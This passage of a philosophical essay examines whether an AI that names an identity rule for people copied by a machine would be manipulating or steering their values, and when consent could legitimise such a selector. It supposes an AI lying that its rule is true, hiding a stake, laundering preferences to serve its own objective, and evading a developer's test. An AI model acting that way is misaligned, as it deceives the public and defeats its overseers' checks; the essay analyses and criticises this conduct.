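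Whether this is manipulation may depend on what the AI believes. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. On her account, an AI that sincerely believed its theory would be mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers think it is enough that the reasons are bad. If the AI doesn't believe the theory and calls it true only to speed up adoption, it is lying, and both sides should agree that it has manipulated people.

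Even if the rule works equally well, the lie changes how people treat those who object. Neighbours who know the rule is arbitrary can sympathise with the woman in the old body as someone who had bad luck, but if they believe it is true, they will see her as an impostor who claims to be Ana. Her husband may feel obliged to leave her. People would also have less reason to revise the rule if it worked badly, since they would not think that being inconvenient made it false. This is close to Lukes's fear that people will accept an arrangement because they think it is part of nature.

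### Developers' rules and European law

AI developers have adopted rules that would forbid most of these tactics. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its AI system, Claude, allows Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Appeals to emotion or self-interest must be accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign, which would cover the hidden stake and many of the private letters. The constitution also notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

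OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. In the 2025 versions, examples of steering include concealing relevant facts and selectively omitting viewpoints, so an AI that kept quiet about the shared rule to get its way would violate the spec. Neither document is proof of how the models behave. Both also mainly concern what an AI says to the person it is talking to, and a truthful public announcement could satisfy them while still giving the AI great power over which convention a society adopts.

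The European Union's AI Act sets a higher bar for prohibiting manipulation. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if those techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An openly arbitrary proposal would almost certainly be lawful under this article. A proposal with a hidden stake might be too, if the rules were equally workable, because significant harm would be hard to show.

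An AI's deception can harm someone other than the person it deceived. If the AI falsely told the registrar that the copy was the real Ana, and he would otherwise have left the house in the old owner's name, the old owner might have a case even though the AI never spoke to her.

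## Whether the proposal steers what people value

An AI could avoid all of these tactics and still change what people care about. Suppose it openly names the successor rule, has no stake in the result and never mentions the subject again. Forty years later, most people about to use the copying machine look forward to waking up as the branch they named and think of the other as a sort of cousin. Nobody has deceived them, and they are happy to feel this way. But their grandparents would have been appalled, and they might feel differently if the AI had named another rule.

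Value steering means changing what people care about towards an end that the influencer has chosen. Whether the AI has done this depends on what changed in the people who adopted the convention, and on why the AI proposed that convention rather than another.

### Complying, believing and caring

An identity rule can affect Ana in three ways before she uses the machine. She may comply with it, for example by naming the copy as her successor on a form because her bank requires it. She may come to believe it, and sincerely say that she will be the woman in the new body. Or she may come to care about her future selves in the way the rule prescribes. Suppose she learns that the woman in the old body will have a painful operation on Friday, while the woman in the new body goes to a concert. If Ana looks forward to the concert and feels only sympathy about the operation, the rule has changed how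 she feels about her own future.

These effects can occur separately. Ana could fill in the form, and even find the arguments for the successor rule convincing, and still dread the operation. If the registry abolished the rule, she would stop complying the same day, but any new feelings might last for years.

Some apparent changes in what Ana values are really changes in what she believes. Perhaps she has always wanted her own future to go well, and the AI has only convinced her that her future is in the new body. In that case she has the same value as before but applies it to a different woman. If she would immediately begin to dread the operation once she stopped believing the rule, her values probably haven't changed.

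The experiments on following rules and recommendations measured compliance, which is poor evidence of what people value. About two-thirds of Suri and colleagues' participants gave up money to follow a rule about plus signs that was attributed to ChatGPT, but this doesn't show that they came to care about plus signs.

### How following a rule might change people

People who comply with the convention could still come to care about it over time. This is plausible, but it is conjecture, because no society has had to live by such an identity rule.

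Under the successor rule, Ana's pension would go to the woman in the new body, so Ana would save for her and choose a flat the woman would like. After ten years of this, Ana might well feel attached to the life she had been planning. The courts would hold the successor responsible for Ana's crimes, which would encourage people to think of the successor's future as the one in which they will answer for what they do now. People would say "I'm moving on Thursday" to mean that a machine would build their successor on Thursday. Their children would learn that Mum is the one in the new body, and might not meet anyone who thought otherwise until they were adults.

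Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe a general version of this process, in which AI systems such as recommenders often change what people do and can, as a side effect, change what they prefer. Language could be an especially easy way to change preferences. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites evidence that language models make human language more like their own. An AI that people talked to every day might therefore affect how they thought about copying just by calling the successor "you".

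There is also reason to doubt the conjecture, because an identity rule, like the imagined law against brown-haired people, might leave people's feelings much as they were. The woman in the old body will presumably dread her operation on Thursday night however she is registered. So the rule would more plausibly change how people feel before copying than afterwards.

The population may also change without any individual changing. Under the successor rule, people who were strongly attached to their bodies would avoid the machine. Forty years later, its users might mostly be people who had never felt that attachment.

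### Rules that could make themselves correct

People who have always driven on the left may come to like it, but that doesn't show that the left was the correct side all along. Identity conventions could be different, because on some theories people's attitudes to their own futures help settle who they are.

On Kovacs's self-making view, many overlapping beings share Ana's body at any moment. After the copying, one of them will continue in the old body and another in the new one. Ana's beliefs about herself don't change what happens to any of them, but they determine which one she refers to when she thinks "I", because the word refers, roughly, to whichever being makes most of those beliefs true. Kovacs applies this to a teleporter like the one Miller imagines. He calls the result "a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy", since the traveller will travel or die according to which she believes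 will happen.

Kovacs also discusses a medical student who divides into two people, one of whom becomes a doctor and the other an unsuccessful artist. If the student seriously planned to finish his studies, he is the one who becomes the doctor, even if he never knew he was going to divide. Ana's ten years of planning therefore matter, because they have given her many beliefs, such as "I will live in that flat", that only the woman in the new body will make true. So the successor rule could become correct about Ana even if she never thought about it as a theory.

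For Kovacs, a belief doesn't count if it rests on misleading empirical evidence, such as fake memories, or if the person has responded badly to her evidence. But he doesn't treat philosophical reasoning as empirical evidence, so a belief that Ana got from bad philosophy could apparently still count. If the AI lied by telling people that the successor rule was the true theory of identity, the lie might then come true for those who believed it.

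In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller argue that whether a person survives depends mainly on that person's desires and feelings. ("Conative" means having to do with wanting.) They describe a woman called Martha who has no self-interested concern for any future in which her body doesn't continue. On their view, she would therefore die in the teleporter, whereas someone who anticipated the replica's experiences would survive.

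They add that people cannot choose these attitudes at will, but that social conventions or lectures may cause them. Their example is Freddie, a student whose concern for her own future follows the views of whichever philosophy lecturer is most eloquent. After an enthusiastic lecture on psychological continuity, she is ready to use the teleporter. An AI more eloquent than any lecturer might have the same effect on much of the population.

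On this theory too, some attitudes don't count. Freddie cannot survive as a dustbin, even if she imagines that she will, because a rational person who knew the facts would realise that a dustbin has no experiences. But this restriction wouldn't obviously exclude any of the three identity rules. It also wouldn't exclude a desire just because an AI had caused it, since Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think people's most basic desires are neither rational nor irrational.

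Even if the successor rule does make itself correct, the registrar can't use this to justify choosing it, because the original rule might have made itself correct in the same way if the AI had proposed that one instead.

It also wouldn't show that the woman in the old body was wrong about herself. She remembers signing for the loan and thinks "I did that". On Kovacs's view, she and the copy are both right to think so, because each uses "I" for a different being that shared Ana's past. The registry can't overrule her by calling her somebody else, because people intend "you" to refer to whatever the listener calls "I". Braddon-Mitchell and Miller similarly conclude that Ana may be right that her future lies with the copy, while the woman in the old body is right that Ana is her past self. If Merricks is right that identity never depends on convention, adopting the rule cannot make it correct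 for anybody.

### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of value

People's values normally change during their lives, so it can't always be wrong to cause such changes. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to change them. AI developers therefore have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones, as *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* also sets out.

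Ammann compares several people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he appreciates the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, but only Elsa's change seems illegitimate. Ammann's criterion is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm keeps showing him jazz videos for a few weeks, and Ammann treats this case as unclear.

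This criterion applies to the process because the result is hard to judge fairly. Once Ana cares only about the woman in the new body, she will think it was good that she stopped worrying about the one in the old body, though before the change she would have called that callous.

Someone would be like Daniel if she read about all three rules, thought for a year about how she felt, and gradually came to identify with her successor. Most people would probably be more like Finley. Nobody would force them to change, but they would pick up the attitude from bank forms and conversation without deciding to explore it.

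The criterion is also harder to meet for a convention than for a taste in music. Finley can close the app, but if Ana notices that she is starting to think of the woman in the old body as a cousin, she can't stop the bank, the courts and her friends from treating that woman as one. Even if everyone in her town disliked what was happening to them, each would have to keep following the rule until they changed it together.

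A change in what people value can be legitimate even if they can't turn back, though. Having a child changes what people care about and can't be undone, yet the change is usually legitimate. But most parents decided to have a child. If people adopted the successor rule only because an AI had named it, they decided to coordinate, and perhaps never considered whether they wanted to come to feel as the rule says.

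A settled rule could also prevent a legitimate change in what people value. Someone who would have come to care equally about both branches may never do so if she grows up under the successor rule. But any settled rule would probably discourage some attitudes, so this is more a reason to keep the subject open to discussion than to reject this rule.

### Evidence that AI systems change values

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems can affect people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a 9-point scale, how immoral they found situations such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the situations with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgements. It argued for leniency if they had rated a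 situation above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For another four situations, a neutral chatbot talked to them about something other than morality.

The table shows average ratings for the 26 participants whose judgements the chatbot tried to move in both directions.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
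| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The design makes these figures hard to interpret. The chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, which is how ratings would tend to move anyway if the first ones were partly random. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this, because those ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, but their evidence is that people found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which doesn't show whether they suspected anything.

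Even if the effect is real, the chatbot produced it through conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that salience alone can change values. The chatbot's effect on how severely participants wanted to punish people was also inconsistent, which suggests that their values may not have changed very deeply. A person's concern for her own future is presumably harder to change than her opinion of a manager's favouritism.

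Ratings don't show whether a change was legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers who want an AI to follow people's changing moral preferences must first understand what is causing the changes. A participant who became stricter because the chatbot pointed out a victim she had overlooked is in a different position from one who did so because it wore her down.

Other recent work is about what could happen if an AI shapes people's preferences and then satisfies them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one version "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. For example, an AI whose objective was more copying might propose the successor rule, wait until people no longer minded leaving their old bodies behind, and then build thousands of machines because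 the public was asking for them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that a system that satisfies preferences it produced is shaping people rather than serving them.

*Inauthentic Value Shifts* adds that changes people don't notice can alienate them from their practical identity, roughly the values by which they understand who they are. An identity rule could do this in an unusually direct way. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the more it matters that the system discloses its influence and that people can contest the result, reverse it and endorse it on reflection.

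### Approval that the rule produced

The people who look forward to waking up as their successors might easily endorse the rule on reflection. Does that make it legitimate?

*In the Beginning Was the Deed*, by the philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), gives a reason for caution. His critical theory principle says that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. A government that drills its subjects into thinking it deserves to rule can't cite their opinion as evidence that it does.

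The principle doesn't apply directly to an AI that only names a rule, because it coerces nobody. But the courts and the registry do coerce people. If the woman in the old body refuses to leave the house, the police will remove her and her neighbours will say that she was wrong to resist. Williams thinks that anyone who coerces a person and claims that she would be wrong to fight back owes her a justification. If people approve of the successor rule only because these institutions have spent forty years enforcing it, their approval can't justify the coercion.

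Williams admits that it is difficult to decide when power has produced someone's acceptance in the relevant sense. In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey describes one test: whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. This test is harder to apply to an identity rule. Even without enforcement, people might accept the successor rule just because they had grown up with it. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads the principle as epistemic, concerned with what people could accept on reflection. On that reading, it would help to know whether people would still approve of the successor rule after learning how the AI chose it and hearing from others who had lived under a different rule.

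The fifty copies of the surgeon are an odd case for the principle. Each wakes up with her opinions, including that the original rule is fair. But she formed that opinion when the rule protected her savings, and it leaves the copies with nothing. If an employer told them that they had always accepted this arrangement, they could fairly answer that they had accepted it as the person it protected.

This reasoning may seem to condemn all upbringing. Parents have enormous power over their children and teach them values, including respect for parents. If acceptance never counted when power had helped produce it, hardly anyone's approval of anything would count.

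Williams's principle rules out only one justification for a power, a certain kind of acceptance, and the power may still have another. Parents who teach a child to be honest can point out that honesty is good for her and for everyone she deals with, without relying on her being grateful at thirty. Williams also thinks that people's political convictions are largely products of history, and that this gives them no reason to give those convictions up. So people brought up under the successor rule needn't distrust their feelings just because those feelings have a cause.

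Upbringing also usually leaves people more able to reject what they were taught. Children meet other families, read books their parents dislike, and grow up to argue with their parents. If one AI has set the rule for the whole world, a child who wonders about the alternatives can't see them in practice anywhere. An upbringing that cut children off from alternatives would be objectionable too.

### The objection from silence

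A defender of the AI could reply that silence would also have shaped people's values. If the AI had said nothing, people might have taken their rule from the film about the copied heiress, and their children would have grown up with the feelings that go with that rule. An AI that could foresee this would be choosing people's values whether or not it spoke.

This is a good objection to the idea that silence is always neutral. It also complicates attempts to measure steering. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system may shift people's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. The differences over time must stay within a fixed budget, and no single step may be too large. The result depends heavily on the baseline. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an index from 0 to 100 measures how strongly people identify with the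 branch they have named, and will be 30, 50 and 70 in successive decades after the AI's announcement.

| Baseline without the announcement | Index in each decade | Differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks much about copying | 20, 20, 20 | 10, 30, 50 | 90 |
| The film popularises the successor rule | 28, 46, 66 | 2, 4, 4 | 10 |

With a budget of 40, the announcement exceeds the limit under the first baseline and is well within it under the second. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the right baseline depends on context, and suggests that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. A society's first identity rule has no such obvious comparison.

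But the objection doesn't show that speaking and keeping quiet are always equally bad. Both affect people's values, but steering also requires trying to give people particular values. The film's director presumably wanted only to sell tickets. An AI would be steering people if it stayed silent because it expected the film to give them the values it preferred. It might not be steering them if it spoke only to spare them years of lawsuits.

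### A substitution test

Two questions could help tell these cases apart. This test is a new proposal and doesn't come from any of the works discussed above.

1. Would the AI accept a random draw among the workable rules in place of its own pick?
2. Does its pick depend on the values it expects people to have as a result?

If the rules are equally workable and the AI only wants people to coordinate, choosing one at random would serve its purpose just as well. An AI that insists on the successor rule must want something else. It may have a good reason, such as thinking that the original rule would leave thousands of copies destitute. But then it doesn't regard the rules as equally workable. It should say so and let people judge the argument.

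An AI that is willing to accept a rule drawn at random from its list could still be steering what people value, because it might have written the list so that every rule would produce the values it wanted. The second question therefore has to cover the AI's choice of which rules to list as well as which one to propose. It should also cover a decision to say nothing.

The AI's own answer to the second question may not be reliable, but its developers could test it. They could give the AI a forecast that the successor rule would make people keener on copying, then a forecast that the original rule would, keeping everything else the same. If it chose the successor rule in 90 runs out of 100 with the first forecast and in 10 out of 100 with the second, its choice would clearly depend on the values it expected people to adopt. Roughly equal numbers would be some evidence that it wasn't steering,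 though a capable AI might detect the test and behave differently.

If the conjecture about compliance is right, an AI that passed the test would still change people's values. The test is only meant to detect whether the AI is aiming at a particular change, and failing it doesn't show that the aim is bad. For example, an AI might name the shared rule because it expects people who share a house with their copies to become more generous. It could say so and ask people whether they want that change, which is a much bigger question than whether they are willing to use the same rule as the bank.

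## Consent to the way the rule is selected

An AI could also ask for people's consent before naming a rule. If it asked them to consent to the successor rule itself, they probably wouldn't agree, because some would prefer another rule and the rest would have no reason to accept this one until they knew that everybody else would. People might agree more easily on a way of picking a rule.

Suppose two neighbours both claim a strip of land between their gardens. They agree to let a retired surveyor decide, and each promises to accept her ruling. She awards the strip to one of them. The other never chose that result and may think it mistaken, but he would wrong his neighbour if he kept planting beans there. If the surveyor had just been walking past and called out the same ruling over the fence, the losing neighbour would have had no duty to follow it.

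The loser may have consented to the process that selected a rule without consenting to the rule itself. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls the reason this consent gives him to comply "content-independent", meaning that he has it whether or not he thinks well of the rule. For example, a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason to follow even the ones she finds useless. If the woman in the old body had agreed to let the AI pick an identity rule, the registrar could tell her why she in particular should give up the house.

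### What makes consent valid

*Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons 1979) describes consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only you are free to act, and taking on an obligation not to interfere. For example, you might consent to a friend handling your finances. No single person is free to choose an identity rule for a whole society, so anyone who consented to the AI choosing one would give up only her own share of the decision.

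People have to consent knowingly, though it is hard to say how much they need to know. David Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, suggests that if I lend you my car without knowing that you will change the radio station, my consent may well stand, but if I don't know that you have no driving licence, it arguably doesn't. Similarly, people's consent may well stand if an AI fails to mention which random-number generator it used, but arguably not if it hides its developer's business in registration software.

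Consent also has to be voluntary. Simmons (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Consent*, excludes consent obtained through coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. He adds that what people consent to must be acceptable, and that most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to become a slave. So even if everyone consented to "whatever rule the AI names", their consent wouldn't cover a rule that made each copy the property of whoever paid for her.

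A rule can be good and still need consent. In his book, Simmons imagines making a friend two promises, one to help him commit murder and the other to give him half a year's income. Only the second promise obliges him, and it does so because he made it, not because giving money away is harmless. Similarly, if the successor rule were monstrous, consent couldn't bind anyone to it, but its being fair doesn't mean that anyone has consented.

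Finally, refusing must not cost too much. Simmons imagines a Chairman Jones, who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. The members say nothing, and by saying nothing they consent. Simmons gives five conditions for taking silence this way:

1. The members know that the situation calls for their consent.
2. They have a reasonable time to object, and know how to do it.
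3. They know when that time runs out.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting won't have extremely bad consequences for them.

Jones could not infer consent from people's silence if objecting required them to cut off an arm or turn a perfect back handspring. He could still infer it if they were only nervous about speaking up, or afraid that he wouldn't give them a lift to the station.

### Going along with the announcement

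The AI never asked for objections to its rule, so people had no set time or agreed way to make them. This makes it harder for the registrar to claim that the woman in the old body consented by going along with the rule like everyone else. The AI could fix this by rewording its announcement, but it could not so easily change what people would lose by refusing.

In the earlier matching game, following the named rule is worth 10*p* and refusing is worth 5(1 − *p*) when a share *p* of the population follows it. Refusing therefore costs

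10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5.

| Share who follow the named rule | Worth of following | Worth of refusing | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Half | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.05 | 9.85 |

People lose nothing by refusing a convention before it has started, but once it has succeeded, a lone dissenter loses almost all the benefit of coordinating because hardly anyone else is still outside the convention. Compliance therefore becomes weaker evidence of consent as the proposal becomes more successful.

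David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* makes a similar argument against the idea that people consent to a government by living under it. Hume argues that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages isn't free to leave. He compares the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Staying on the ship doesn't show that the man consents to the captain's authority. Hume also thought it absurd to infer consent from people who believe they owe allegiance by birth, since they don't think they have a choice. For the same reason, we can't infer consent from people who take the AI's rule to be simply the way things are.

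Consent can be valid even when refusing would leave a person worse off. A patient who will die without an operation can still validly consent to it. But the patient explicitly agrees, and the surgeon didn't make her ill. The manager at Ana's bank only goes along with the rule, and the AI's announcement created the disadvantage she would face by holding out.

Tacit consent still has defenders. In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) defines it as the absence of active dissent rather than as living in a place. This definition suits conventions better, because people can follow a rule at the bank and still protest against it. However, it doesn't let the registrar say that the woman in the old body consented, because she came to the registry to complain.

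Ana herself more plausibly consented. The successor rule was already in force when she used the machine, and she knew about it, filled in the form and could have stayed at home. Someone who was dying and needed a new body would have had less choice. Unlike Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard the ship asleep, Ana chose to take part. However, two women woke up afterwards, and her consent may not cover both of them.

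### Consent given before the copying

Suppose Ana had gone further and freely signed an agreement to accept whichever rule the AI picked, before it named one. Whether her signature binds the two women who wake up seems to depend on which of them is the person who signed, which is the question the identity rule is supposed to settle.

| Rule the AI picks | Who counts as having signed | Who loses most |
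|---|---|---|
| Original rule | The woman in the old body | The copy |
| Shared rule | Both women | Neither, if they share equally |
| Successor rule, with the copy named | The copy | The woman in the old body |

Under either of the rules that leave one woman with nothing, the agreement binds only the woman who gets everything. The loser can say, "If I'm not Ana, I never signed." If the registrar insists that she did sign, he admits that she is Ana and has to explain why Ana's house belongs to someone else. Consent theory also gives the loser some support because, as Simmons explains, it holds that nobody can inherit a political obligation or acquire one unwittingly.

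A society could avoid the contradiction by using one rule for promises and another for property. Promises might follow memory, so that both women have to keep the agreement they remember signing, whatever happens to the house. On Kovacs's view of the self, both can truly say "I signed that". But the rule about promises is also an identity rule, and somebody has to select it without relying on Ana's consent. Using two rules would also be hard on the woman who gets none of the property, because she would still be bound by all of Ana's promises.

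A trust would work better for the house. Before the copying, Ana could transfer it to a trustee, with instructions to give it to whichever branch the AI's rule favoured. The other branch would then have no claim to it, even if she had never promised to give it up, because Ana would have given the house away before either branch existed. Children whose mother leaves her house to a charity are in much the same position. But Ana can't put her marriage in a trust, and she can't get rid of a loan this way unless the bank agrees.

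Asking both women again when they wake up won't help much, because each already knows whether she has won and the rule is in force. If Ana cared about both women when she signed, her earlier agreement is still some evidence that the gamble was reasonable for the two of them together. A surgeon's agreement to the original rule doesn't provide similar evidence if she agrees because the rule protects her savings from her fifty copies.

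### Consent that people would have given

If few people actually consented, it may be enough that they would have consented. According to this argument, everyone would have accepted any workable rule rather than have none, and the successor rule is workable, so everyone would have accepted it.

Simmons grants that a person's behaviour may show that he would have consented if asked, but denies that this is a way of consenting. Enoch remarks that hypothetical consent seems hard to do without in some cases, yet it is perplexing how it could make any moral difference. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious man relies on what he would have wanted, but she cannot ask him, whereas an AI that can address everybody at the same time could have asked them all.

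The argument also doesn't show that people would have accepted the AI as the one to pick the rule. If they would have accepted any workable rule, they would have accepted the successor rule, but it doesn't follow that they would have let the AI choose it, any more than the parents who liked both "Alice" and "Ruth" agreed to let the midwife choose. The premise may not be true of everyone either. The woman in the old body might say that she would have accepted losing her house only if she had first had a fair chance of keeping it. In that case she would have consented to a process that gave her that chance, and the AI didn't use one.

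### Refusals that would have been wrong

Estlund offers a more promising substitute, which he calls normative consent. Everyone agrees that consent sometimes doesn't count, for instance when it is forced. Estlund asks why a refusal to consent should always count, however badly the person behaves in refusing. After a plane crash, a flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse. If nobody can have authority over him without his consent, he escapes her authority by being despicable, which Estlund finds hard to believe. On his view, Joe's refusal is null, and she has the same authority over him as if he had agreed.

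Her authority holds even when she makes modest mistakes. If she sends Joe for bandages when it would be wiser to secure the fresh water first, he should normally still fetch the bandages. She also doesn't need to ask him to accept her authority. His refusal would have had no effect, so he loses nothing important by not getting the chance to refuse. An AI could use this argument to justify not asking people for their consent.

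The account fits the registrar well, because so many people depend on the register that he would be wrong to reject every reasonable way of choosing a rule. One might object that their dependence obliges him directly, so consent adds nothing. Estlund answers this sort of objection by saying that certain facts can require a person to accept an authority without already putting him under it. Whether or not that is right in general, normative consent would explain why the registrar should apply the AI's rule even if he can think of a slightly better one.

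It fits Ana's case much less well. The flight attendant is the obvious person to lead, and injured people can't wait while the passengers hold an election. A society with a new copying machine can probably take a year to decide, and it has other selectors available. Ana might be wrong to refuse every process and still be entitled to refuse this one.

Estlund also accepts that some wrongful refusals keep their force. If you have often lent me your car, I may be wrong not to lend you mine for a trip to the cinema, but you still can't take it. A person's refusal of sex counts even if she had a duty to agree. By contrast, if a roommate never lets you play the stereo, his refusals eventually stop counting. Estlund doesn't claim to know exactly which wrongful refusals keep their force. He points out that when a refusal of authority is null, the person only acquires a duty to obey, and nobody gains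 permission to interfere with her body or property. At most, then, normative consent could give the woman in the old body a duty to move out, without permitting the police to remove her.

Edmundson (2011) argues that consent theories, including Estlund's, have too few of the virtues of everyday consent to support a duty to obey the state. One of those virtues is presumably that asking a person is a good way to learn what she stands to lose. An AI that decided, without asking Ana, that she would be wrong to refuse might never learn that she was born in the house.

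### Who picks the selector

Suppose people decide to consent properly and in advance to a selector, which might be this AI, a rival AI, a lottery or a vote. Most of them would rather share a selector than hold out for their favourite, so they face another coordination problem. The AI is again the likely solution because everyone is already listening to it, and "let me choose" stands out just as much as "use the successor rule" did. If people then ask how to choose a selector, the AI can propose a method for that too.

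Buchanan and Keohane describe a problem of this kind for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which help states coordinate only if the states first coordinate on supporting them. Buchanan and Keohane say that the rule of the road raises no question of legitimacy, because people are unlikely to disagree about which side to drive on. The question arises when everyone wants some institution but different parties prefer different ones. Judging an institution legitimate then allows people to support it for moral reasons even though none of them thinks it ideal. This works only if the standard of legitimacy is less demanding than full justice. Legitimacy can also serve as a focal point, so that people converge on the selector that meets a public standard instead of the one everybody has heard of.

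Buchanan later developed this into the Metacoordination View, which Maffettone and Ulas (2019) largely endorse in *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence*. On this view, philosophers can't work out the standards for an institution from first principles. People have to converge on them in a morally defensible way. Maffettone and Ulas point out that this leaves open who should take part and what moral limits apply. Both gaps matter here, because a standard settled only by people in original bodies may ignore copies, and if the AI drafts the standard, people may settle on "the most intelligent selector is the best one".

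The regress doesn't end there, because people could also disagree about how to run that process. Maffettone and Ulas accept that philosophers who discuss it contribute to a further "meta-metacoordination". Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau tried to end a similar regress with a unanimous agreement to form a society, after which the majority could bind everyone else. On Simmons's reading, that agreement could bind only the people who made it, not later generations, so a similar agreement here wouldn't bind anyone the machine makes next year. Hume, as Klein (2026) explains, thought that convention, not consent, leads people to see their government as legitimate. If he was right, requiring consent at every level would make every government illegitimate, along with the convention the AI proposed.

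An AI can make the regress less worrying without ending it. It could propose only that people choose a selector by a certain date, list several candidates besides itself and state no preference. People would then rely on salience to settle when they decide, which few of them care about, but would choose for themselves how to decide. An AI that proposed itself at every level would deserve much more suspicion.

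### A selector whose reasoning people cannot follow

People may not be able to give informed consent to a selector far more intelligent than they are. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds, and asks what would happen if a superintelligent AI had binding authority over some part of public life.

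Rost separates two reasons why people might not be able to follow such a system's reasoning. The reasoning may be opaque, as with COMPAS, a program that an American court used in sentencing to predict whether offenders would commit more crimes. COMPAS was a simple statistical model, but its developer kept its workings secret. Disclosure or better tools can, in principle, remove this opacity. The reasoning may instead be incomprehensible, so that people couldn't follow it even if they could see every step. Rost expects this of a superintelligent AI, since an AI that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose much of its advantage.

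People consent to surgery without following the surgeon's reasoning, because they or someone they trust can check how her patients have fared. Rost thinks a track record is also the most promising basis for an AI's authority, but sees two difficulties. The AI may change the world so much that nobody can tell how things would have gone without it, and it may anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. Suppose people judge the successor rule by the number of lawsuits over houses, which falls by 80% in ten years. The rule may be working well, or the losers may have given up. The AI may also have chosen the rule because it knew people would count lawsuits. People might have to ask the AI whether lawsuits are a good measure.

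These difficulties are milder for a proposal than for binding authority, and they don't affect everything a selector does. If three rules are equally workable, choosing among them takes no intelligence. People can watch a public draw and check afterwards whether the bank and the registry are using the same rule. They depend on the AI's reasoning only when it decides which rules go on the list or assures them that the listed rules are equally workable. Judging which rules are good enough is the only part of the job that calls for an unusually intelligent machine, but people can give informed consent much more easily to an AI that only draws a rule than to one that makes that judgment.

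### What a valid advance authorisation would contain

Rost defines a limited role for a superintelligent AI. Among other conditions, the role has a specified domain, humans can override or dissolve it, and people must reauthorise it periodically. Rost doesn't claim this arrangement would work, but people could sign an agreement with similar terms before an AI picks their identity rule.

The agreement would first have to limit its scope. It might let the AI draw once from three rules that people had written, and apply the result only to the debts and property of those who use the machine after a certain date. It could leave decisions about marriages to the spouses. Rost warns that legislatures might keep handing over new subjects because an AI had done well with the last one. Each step would be properly authorised, but together they would hand over more than anyone had intended. To guard against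 this, the AI would need a new agreement for each new question.

Everyone would also get the same document disclosing how the AI will choose, who wrote the list, what the AI's developer stands to gain and who is likely to lose under each rule. If the AI would judge the rules as well as draw one, the document should warn people that they may be unable to check its reasons.

People would need an easy way to refuse before the AI names a rule, while they would still lose little by refusing. A short form and a few months' notice might be enough. The agreement could lapse unless, say, nine people in ten signed. If they did, the remaining tenth would still have to live among people who used the rule, without having consented to it. But the agreement could reduce what they lose by refusing, for example by compensating them or letting them stay in their houses until a court had heard their cases.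 Simmons mentions that consent theorists could have allowed a government to be legitimate for some citizens and not for others, though he knew of none who had. That description seems right here. The agreement would give those who signed it a reason to comply, but those who refused would need a different one.

Finally, people would need a way to reopen the choice. The Romans limited a dictator to six months, but an identity rule would need longer because people plan their lives around it. A review after five years would give a say to copies who didn't exist when the others signed, though it is hard to know how many votes the surgeon's fifty copies should have. Any change would have to spare people who had relied on the old rule, perhaps by applying only to later copies. The agreement would also have to name a fallback, such as a fresh draw on a known date. Without one, the bank and the registry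 would keep using the successor rule after the agreement expired.

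## Lotteries, votes and deliberation as ways to select the rule

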